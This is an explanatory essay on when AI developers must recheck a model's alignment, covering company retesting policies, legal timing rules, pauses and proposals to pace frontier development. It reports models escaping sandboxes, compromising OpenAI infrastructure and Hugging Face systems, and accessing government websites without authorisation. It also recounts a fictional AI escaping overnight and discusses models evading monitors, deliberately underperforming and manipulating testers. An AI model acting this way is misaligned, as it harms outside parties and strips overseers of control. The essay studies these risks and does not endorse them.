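The slow rise does give researchers more time to invent a better test. At five points a year, they have about 42 weeks before the model gains another four points, compared with about seven weeks at 30 points a year. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for failures that the present tests would miss, and a long series of clean results may convince a developer that this search is unnecessary.

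### An overnight leap in an unused model

Suppose a model gains 20 points in a single night of training. That is five times the validity margin, so the developer can't rely on any of the earlier alignment results. The developer stores the model's weights securely and lets nobody use it or build on it until testers have revalidated it. If they find a flaw they cannot repair, the developer deletes the model.

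This extreme capability jump has clearly outpaced the checks. But if the developer keeps to its rule, the main effect is a longer wait, perhaps much longer than the usual eight weeks, because testers designed their methods for weaker models.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story in which a company leaves an AI called Sable to think for 16 hours overnight. The danger is concentrated in that run and in the tests that follow. During the run, long before any release, Sable works out how to get past its restrictions and escape. Collier, replying to Harms, objects that this requires a radical break from earlier systems. Another commenter answers that Sable's thoughts resemble those of existing models, but its greater ability lets it act on them.

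On either reading of the story, the rule has to cover dangers during both training and testing. If the model trains with access to tools and a network, people may not get the chance to switch it off in the morning. As for testing, *AGI Ruin* argues that a model much more intelligent than humans could probably manipulate them if they merely read its output. A developer that took this seriously could not let its testers question the model freely, which would make an adequate check even harder.

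### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The overnight leap shows that a model is not necessarily dangerous just because it improves faster than its alignment can be rechecked. The model may still be aligned, or its developer may have kept it switched off. If people are already using the model, they are relying on it without good evidence that it is still aligned, which is a serious risk even if no harm results.

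Capabilities don't have to outrun the checks to be dangerous, either. Progress could be slow, the tests could be adequate, and testers could find a serious flaw with months to spare, but the developer could still release the model because a rival was about to release its own. No definition of revalidation time removes this counterexample, though stretching the definition to include research that nobody knows is needed would bring the hidden flaw back within the claim.

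Kulveit cautions that continuity does not imply safety. Even if nobody misused or ignored the tests, developers aligned each human-level system almost perfectly, and every model passed its check on time, people could still end up powerless, with no idea what was happening in a world run by AI. Comparing capability jumps with rechecking time shows whether a developer can know, before relying on a model, that its alignment evidence still applies, but the world can become dangerous even when the developer can know this.

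## Rules that say when a model must be tested again

Comparing capability gains with checking time cannot rule out every danger, but a developer still has to decide when to test a model again. It rarely knows the rate of capability gain, r, the revalidation time, T, or the validity margin, D, well enough to calculate the answer. Safety policies and laws therefore use simpler triggers:

- a step, such as a fourfold rise in the computing power behind a model;
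- a calendar interval, such as three months;
- an event, such as a release or the first use by staff.

Choosing a step requires a guess about D, the capability gain over which old results still hold. The step has to be smaller than D because the model may keep improving during the test. If a developer starts a test after every gain of s, and the model improves at rate r while the test runs for time T, the old results have to hold over a gain of s + rT.

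With a calendar interval of C, the old results have to cover a gain of r(C + T). Choosing C therefore means guessing both r and D, and the interval becomes too long if progress speeds up. The revalidation time, T, also limits how short C can be, because a team that needs four months for a good test can't finish one every three months without running several at once.

An event trigger requires a new test when an event is assumed to change the model, or what the model can affect, so much that the old results are no longer enough. It doesn't depend on an estimate of steady progress. It can also require the test results before anyone relies on the model.

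### The first policies counted computing power

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a model trained with twice the computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

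Anthropic also included a safety margin in the policy, aiming to design tests that gave a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern. A model could narrowly avoid the warning, grow fourfold before its next test, and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level while the test ran. This is the same reasoning as s + rT, with a stated number for the margin, although the margin was for dangerous capabilities, not alignment.

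OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

### A compute step in months

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a step of size s takes ln(s)/ln(g) years. If training compute stays constant and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a fourfold step takes 0.77 years, or about nine months.

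At twice that pace, one year brings as much progress as two years did before, which is 36-fold growth (six times six). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a doubled rate of progress the same way, and its example is a ninefold yearly gain that becomes 81-fold. The table shows how long each company's original step would take at each pace.

| Original step | At sixfold growth a year | At 36-fold growth a year |
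|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, twofold | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic, fourfold | 9.3 months | 4.6 months |
| Google DeepMind, sixfold | 12 months | 6 months |

At either speed, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's three-month limits would have required a new test before their compute steps did. The factor of 1.5 that Anthropic left for testing would last 2.7 months at the slower speed and 1.4 months at the faster one, so an eight-week check would fit only at the slower speed.

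A large training run can reach a fourfold step much sooner. A 100-day run that uses 16 times the computing power of the last tested model, at a steady rate, reaches the first fourfold step on day 25 and the second on day 100. A compute trigger is most useful in such a run, because under a three-month limit, most of the growth would happen before anyone tested the model.

### Gains that a compute step misses

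Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking effective compute through a measure such as a model's loss on a test set. That loss barely changes when reinforcement learning makes a model more capable, so a rule based on it would not have required a new test between GPT-4o and o3.

A rule based on training compute would still miss some jumps in capability. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability per unit of compute, and a developer can improve an existing model without further training by giving it better tools, a memory or more time to reason. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a new ability such as computer use may need its own assessment even when the model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks.

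Anthropic and Google DeepMind included their three-month limits partly for this reason. A calendar limit catches improvements that don't show up in any measure of compute, but it may catch them late. If a developer adds a powerful new tool the day after a test, almost three months can pass before the next test.

### From three months to six

Within a year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, as it acknowledges in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The testers used the extra days to improve their methods for drawing out the model's full abilities. Anthropic also found that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques.

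The second version of the policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold step but extended the calendar limit to six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. The new version also dropped the sixfold buffer and added informal estimates of how further research would affect capabilities.

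Lengthening the interval was a reasonable response to long testing times, but it does not keep old results valid for longer. If capabilities rise steadily, doubling the interval doubles the gain between the starts of consecutive tests. At 36-fold growth a year, models would now reach the fourfold step before the calendar limit, so the policy would depend more heavily on the measure that misses reinforcement learning.

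The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected, on more practical grounds, that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or compute had grown fourfold, and to run the full assessment if so. Without a fixed date for that check, the full assessment could be late even though the thresholds are precise. The post argued for a firm promise of a full assessment at least every six months.

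### What company policies require in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the fourfold step. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's models and actions up to a date no more than 30 days before publication.

Each report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must also cover internally deployed models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. These include, at a minimum, any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

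Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

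The separate analysis matters because models can improve a lot in six months. At the rate METR estimates for Anthropic's recent progress, they gain 14 to 15 points on Anthropic's own index in that time, almost twice the estimated gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In 30 days, they would gain about 2.4 points, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, which could be weeks after staff start using the model.

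The August 2026 report shows that the rules can apply to an unreleased model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report described an internal model that staff used heavily and was noticeably better at many internal tasks. The report came out on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the longest gap the policy allows. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarks that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

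Another of Anthropic's rules depends partly on the speed of progress. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must examine the private version. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for Anthropic to see or expect the rate of progress to double, when it can plausibly attribute the doubling largely to automation.

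It can be hard to tell when the threshold has been met. In a November filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met it. He explains that both can be true, because the filing covers the company's research and the card covers a single model. But the review rule refers to models, so it is unclear whether the filing alone would make outside review compulsory.

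An outside reviewer might also have chosen an earlier date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July, almost four months before the filing, had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

OpenAI now ties testing mainly to events, with safety reviews before staff use a model and before its public release. Google's framework relies on alert thresholds and no longer specifies an increase in compute or a number of months between tests. Google can therefore adapt its schedule quickly, though outsiders can't easily tell whether a test is overdue.

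### The February report and Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy on 24 February 2026, the same day that staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The *Risk Report* (2026) says it considers all the company's models, including those run only internally, but it names Opus 4.6 as "our most capable model" and focuses its analysis on that model.

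After the Mythos Preview system card revealed the date, forum commenters asked whether the report should have covered the new model. Under the rule then in force, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* quotes, reports covered an internal model if Anthropic determined that it could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models. The commenters thought Mythos Preview clearly posed such risks. Its progress during training had also prompted Anthropic's 24-hour review.

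The defence is that Anthropic may not have determined that yet. The review had found no coherent misaligned goals, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model. Another commenter noted that a company trying to keep the model out of the report could have delayed internal use by a day. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know whether staff got access before or after the report came out.

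The wording probably allowed the omission, since it left the decision to Anthropic. Even so, the report covered the risks of a model that was no longer the strongest one in use at the company. Anthropic did not publicly announce Mythos Preview for another 42 days. It later published a separate report on that model's misalignment risk.

Later changes to the policy settle part of the dispute. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could have chosen a coverage date in late January, which would clearly have allowed the February report to leave out Mythos Preview. But if Anthropic had determined on 24 February that the model posed significantly greater risks, it would have had to publish a separate analysis by 26 March, 12 days before the announcement. If it had determined this only in late March, the deadline would have fallen after the announcement. A rule that counted the deadline from the day staff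 first used the model would avoid this uncertainty.

### Timing rules in law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to complete a full risk assessment before placing a covered model on the EU market. During development, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it defines itself, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

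The signatory must also update its report on a model if something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power when the model is used, all of which a trigger based on training compute could miss. For its most capable models on the market, the signatory must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

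California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mostly sets deadlines for disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must review its safety framework at least once a year. The law leaves the developer to explain how it decides that a modification is substantial, so the developer largely determines how much a model can change before a new report is due.

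SB 53 addresses internal use more than most rules do. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state could therefore learn about a model like Mythos Preview before its release. But the summary covers only assessments the developer has done, and the law sets no deadline for doing one after staff first use a model.

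New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, was amended to resemble California's SB 53 more closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. These deadlines could prompt a new alignment check after an incident, but they do not set a date for one beforehand.

### Which triggers cover alignment

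Anthropic's original fourfold step and three-month limit required tests only for dangerous capabilities, not for alignment. Several newer rules go further.

| Rule | Does it require alignment to be checked again? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Yes, with alignment test results for each model the report has to cover |
| OpenAI's review before staff use | Yes, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended |
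| Google's alert thresholds | No, they concern dangerous capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly, since signatories have to assess the risk of losing control of a model, including its tendencies |
| SB 53 | Not by name, though developers have to address the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use |

The previous version of Anthropic's policy had an alignment trigger. A model that crossed one of the thresholds for automated research would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals. Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed that threshold, so when it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

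Anthropic (2025) had earlier written a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It stopped adding evidence on 20 August and finalised the report 67 days later. According to METR, Anthropic claimed that the report's conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. That scope is a validity margin for alignment evidence, defined in words rather than in points on an index.

A retesting rule that works for dangerous capabilities can still be wrong for alignment. If a strong model cannot help someone build a weapon, a model that is weaker in every relevant skill probably can't either, and developers often use such comparisons to avoid repeating expensive tests. But a weaker model does not necessarily behave as well as a stronger one. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, but some of its training had made it more dishonest. Anthropic's current rule would not require a separate analysis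 for the public release of such a model, because it is not significantly more capable than one the company has already analysed. Its alignment results could wait for the next periodic report.

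## Pauses, gates and shared limits that make development wait

If a model improves faster than its developer can recheck its alignment, the developer can check faster, take smaller steps or make development wait. Faster checks shorten the revalidation time, T, and waiting lowers the rate of capability gain, r. Smaller steps do neither, and they keep each new model within the validity margin, D, only if the developer stops at each step until the check is finished.

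A developer that checks one model at a time, and never moves more than D points beyond the last model it checked, can gain at most D points in each checking period T. If D is four points and T is eight weeks, the limit is 26 points a year, however fast the developer can train new models. A developer that could otherwise gain 60 points a year would have to slow down by more than half or finish each check in about three and a half weeks.

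Stopping all training during each check slows development even more. At 30 points a year, a model takes about seven weeks to gain four points, and testers then take eight weeks to check it, so the overall pace falls to about 14 points a year. The developer could get back to 26 points a year by training the next model during the check, but it would then be building on a model it had not finished checking.

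### Many small steps or a few large ones

Suppose a developer wants to gain 24 points in total. The table shows how the size of its steps affects the time it spends on checks, and how long each check could last before the total exceeded 48 weeks.

| Size of each step | Number of checks | Total time at eight weeks per check | Longest check that keeps the total to 48 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12 | 96 weeks | 4 weeks |
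| 4 points | 6 | 48 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 8 points | 3 | 24 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 24 points | 1 | 8 weeks | 48 weeks |

Doubling the size of each step saves time only if the check takes less than twice as long. It saves a lot of time if every check takes eight weeks regardless of step size. But after an eight-point step, twice the assumed margin, testers can no longer rely on the old results and may have to build new tests, which could lengthen the check. Nobody has published enough data to show whether it would take less than twice as long.

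Small steps also make flaws easier to trace, because less has changed since the last model. If a check misses a flaw, the flawed model is only slightly more capable than one the developer already understands.

The main weakness of gates that compare each model only with its predecessor is that they can miss gradual drift. Suppose testers accept any model whose rate of misbehaviour is less than 1.5 times its predecessor's, and each new model's rate is 1.4 times the last. Every model passes, but after six steps the rate is 7.5 times as high as at the start. Testers therefore need to compare each model with an early baseline as well as with its predecessor.

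Developers already take many small steps. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had to test them more often too. A sensible step is probably a little smaller than D for the most dangerous behaviour, since a developer that overestimates D will not find out until a check goes wrong.

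### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training twice in 2026. In August it paused some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run, for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. In response, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and began rewriting its safety rules.

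OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes what appears to be the same incident. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Without being told to, they also attacked and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

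The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

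Both pauses were mainly about containment, or keeping models inside their test environments. The changes that eWeek lists for August would limit the harm a misaligned model could do, but they would not show whether a model was aligned. The September pause may have delayed some alignment checks, because it stopped evaluation as well as training.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found when it checked the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Beaumont reports that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

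The pauses gained little time. The frontier advances 16.6 points a year on the public ECI, or about half a point in eleven days. The main benefit of the pauses was the chance to change how OpenAI trains its models, and those changes can keep reducing risk long after training resumes.

### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI reviews a model's safety before staff use it and again before its public release. Each review works as a gate, because the model is held back until there is a result, however many days that takes. The first review includes alignment tests.

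A gate before staff use cannot prevent harm during training, so OpenAI has also added controls to training. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would put a gate inside training.

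How strict these gates are depends on the people who run them. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards against severe risks, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) acknowledges that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and calls for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

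### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposes such a standard, in which developers would agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misconduct in a model's written reasoning. Ideally, the first limit would lead to others.

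The proposal responds to the possibility that models will need more checking as checking becomes harder. Pachocki expects that as loss falls, models will gain new transformative abilities and become more aware of evaluation and training, while today's main methods of auditing alignment get worse. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to test such models, and how to challenge the safety case for each, by the time anyone first uses them, which is earlier than a rule tied to public release would require.

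Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the proposal does not give a level for the first limit or a starting date. One candidate is a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects the new abilities. At the recent rate of improvement, OpenAI could go from 0.76 to that range in about 5 to 6 months. Anthropic's interpretability team plans its work over 6 to 18 months, so developers might reach such a limit well before they had the tools to go beyond it.

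Choosing where to set the limit is hard because nobody knows what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's graph. This uncertainty is also a reason to have a limit, since developers cannot write tests for abilities they have not foreseen.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. A rule that stops training when loss per token falls below 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first.

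Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, as long as both companies used the same text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. Mowshowitz suggests that, until one exists, people track how loss changes within each company's family of models.

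### Kaplan's objections and alternative

Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three weaknesses in using loss, which the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises. The most basic is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

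Developers could also game the limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse, at almost no cost and without making the finished model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite.

An auditor would easily notice that trick, but other cases are less clear. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change the model's measured loss. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden.

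The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce misalignment, according to 凤凰网科技. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit meant to give testers more time could therefore also increase the number of faults they need to find.

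This objection is the most serious for the comparison between capability gains and checking time, because capability could keep rising while each model became harder to revalidate. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal, because a limited standard could be a start and developers could add rules for later training.

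Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first would show jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o3. The second is closer to what a safety limit should measure, because a clean alignment result is less reliable if the model can evade its monitors. The third could show that r is about to rise.

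Capability scores are noisy, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test of evasion. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A developer could use that forecast to book testers early, then use the finished model's scores to decide how much checking it needs.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Two months before Pachocki's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing capability gains. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models and letting outside evaluators confirm that they have. Training and technical progress would continue under his proposal.

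Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to solve later alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had much more informative models to study, and AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster.

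The Hugging Face incident was the other reason for the change of mind. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

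The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where coordination is legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

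The limit in the second step is close to the idea behind rT/D, since it concerns progress that moves faster than checking. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

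### Limits on compute for capabilities

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield propose restricting the computing power companies use to improve capabilities. The limit could cover pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments with new algorithms, so developers would have less reason to shift effort from one kind of training to another.

Suppose a company spends 60% of its computing power on improving capabilities and a rule cuts that to 20%. If progress is proportional to the computing power used, it slows threefold. If progress is proportional to the square root of that computing power, it slows by a factor of about 1.7. The company could use the freed 40% for alignment tests, which might shorten T while r falls. But more computers would not speed up human judgement or replace weeks of use by staff.

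A fixed limit would also weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, they offset a threefold cut in compute in about seven months. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under the rule, since researchers need compute to test new ideas. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, would rather measure loss than compute, partly because compute efficiency seems to be driving much of the recent acceleration.

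The rule would need to define capabilities work clearly. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a company would have an incentive to call such work safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute and gives Anthropic's own figures. Outside evaluators could compare figures like these with a company's records of its training runs.

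### Competition and who sets the pace

A company that waits while its rivals continue falls behind. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development entirely is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. On this view, a careful country that waited alone could lose its influence over how others build AI without making the world's most capable models any safer.

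That is a strong argument against a company waiting alone for long, but a weaker one against an eight-week check. How long a company can wait without falling behind depends on the size of its lead, and each would lose less ground if the leading companies agreed to wait together. In its paper, OpenAI favours combining joint action by laboratories with government measures that change their incentives, but it leaves specific proposals on pacing for later.

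An agreement can also favour the companies that write it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Even if his concern is sincere, the company has a financial interest in the rules.

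The type of limit affects who benefits. Suppose one company has a loss of 0.72, its rival has a loss of 0.80, and both improve by 0.156 a year. The leader is about six months ahead. Under a shared limit of 0.70, the leader stops after about seven weeks and the rival eventually catches up. If both companies must instead slow down by the same proportion, the leader keeps its advantage in loss, and the rival takes longer than six months to reach the leader's current loss. Karpf's concern therefore applies more to a limit on speed than to a limit on capability, and it is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set either one.

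### The cost of delayed benefits

Delaying a useful model also delays whatever good it would have done. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes about a father who died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. If AI brings such cures, even a delay of a few months could lead to many deaths.

The loss from waiting depends on what is withheld or halted. If a developer withholds only its newest model, researchers can keep using earlier ones, and the loss is whatever the newest model would have added during the check. A halt to all training for several years would cause a far greater loss. The benefit of waiting depends on how likely the check is to find a serious flaw that the developer can fix.

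The writer Venkatesh Rao argues that pacing serves progress, and Lehane similarly claims that safety lets progress go further and benefit more people. OpenAI's pauses give this some support, since a containment failure interrupted the company's training. But a check that finds nothing still delays the benefits, so advocates of pacing have to show that the failures prevented by checks justify the delay.

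### Whether outsiders can verify a limit

A company could promise to pause development and then continue in secret. Companies train models in private data centres, and the loss, code and compute records that would reveal a violation are also commercial secrets. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss data gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows one way around this difficulty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. An evaluator with similar rights could confirm that a model was below a limit without publishing the model's loss. The public would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, but that is better than relying on the company alone.

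Both companies have begun working with evaluators this way. In November OpenAI announced a first phase of this work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for providing a secure on-site environment, settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

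Embedded evaluators help only at companies that let them in. A limit that included China would need similar access there or some way to check compliance from outside. This remains one of the hardest steps in Amodei's plan.

### Gains that build up during a pause

A pause in training does not necessarily stop research. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while a limit prevents their use, the unused improvements build up into what AI forecasters call an overhang. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these improvements, or that the company could use them all at once if it broke the limit or the limit ended. Lorica notes that Anthropic raises a similar concern, that laboratories could spend the pause finding better ways to train models.

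Suppose capability would otherwise rise by 30 points a year, and a six-month limit keeps the gains from reaching any model but does not slow the research behind them. When the limit ends, the next model could be 15 points better than the last, which is nearly four times the assumed validity margin. The limit would then have turned a steady rise into a jump large enough to make earlier alignment results unreliable.

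Other forms of waiting have the same problem. A company under a compute limit could move its computers back to capabilities work, and a long delay before deployment can leave a much stronger model unreleased inside the laboratory. To reduce the overhang, Larsen and colleagues would restrict progress on pretraining algorithms as well as large training runs. The restriction on algorithms would be harder to enforce, since an idea for a better algorithm may exist only in a researcher's notes.

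They still think a temporary limit can be worthwhile. An overhang makes the limit harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. That time is valuable if researchers use it to build a better alignment test, because they will still have the test when the limit ends.

Developers could also lift the limit gradually. In the example, they could release the 15 points in four steps of no more than four points each. With an eight-week check for each step, that would take 32 weeks after the six-month limit. A company eager to catch up would have little patience for this, so an agreement to pause should include the rules for starting again.

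### A milestone or a fixed wait

A pause can end on a set date or when researchers reach a milestone. A date is easy to verify and lets companies and governments plan ahead, but someone has to guess T, the time needed to recheck alignment, in advance. If a model fails its audit three times, an eight-week wait ends before the developer has finished repairing it. If the model passes at once and further tests add little, the last weeks of the wait may needlessly delay its benefits.

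The comparison between capability gains and checking time is therefore a reason to make development wait for a milestone. For an ordinary new model, the milestone is the end of adequate revalidation, including any repairs. If the present tests no longer work, developers also need a milestone of the kind Pachocki proposes. For example, another month of monitoring written reasoning would not help much if the model no longer wrote its reasoning down.

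A milestone has to be concrete enough that a company under pressure cannot just declare it met. For example, developers could require a new monitor to catch 95% of planted sabotage, including cases where the model's written reasoning gives no clue. Outsiders would design the cases and judge the result.

The monitor could pass that test with today's model and still fail on a much stronger one, so the next limit should be no more than one validity margin beyond the most capable model on which the monitor has worked. Developers would then have to show that the monitor still worked before going past that limit.

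A minimum waiting period can still be useful alongside a milestone, because some rare failures appear only after weeks of monitored use. But when the period ends, the developer should continue only if it has the results it was waiting for.
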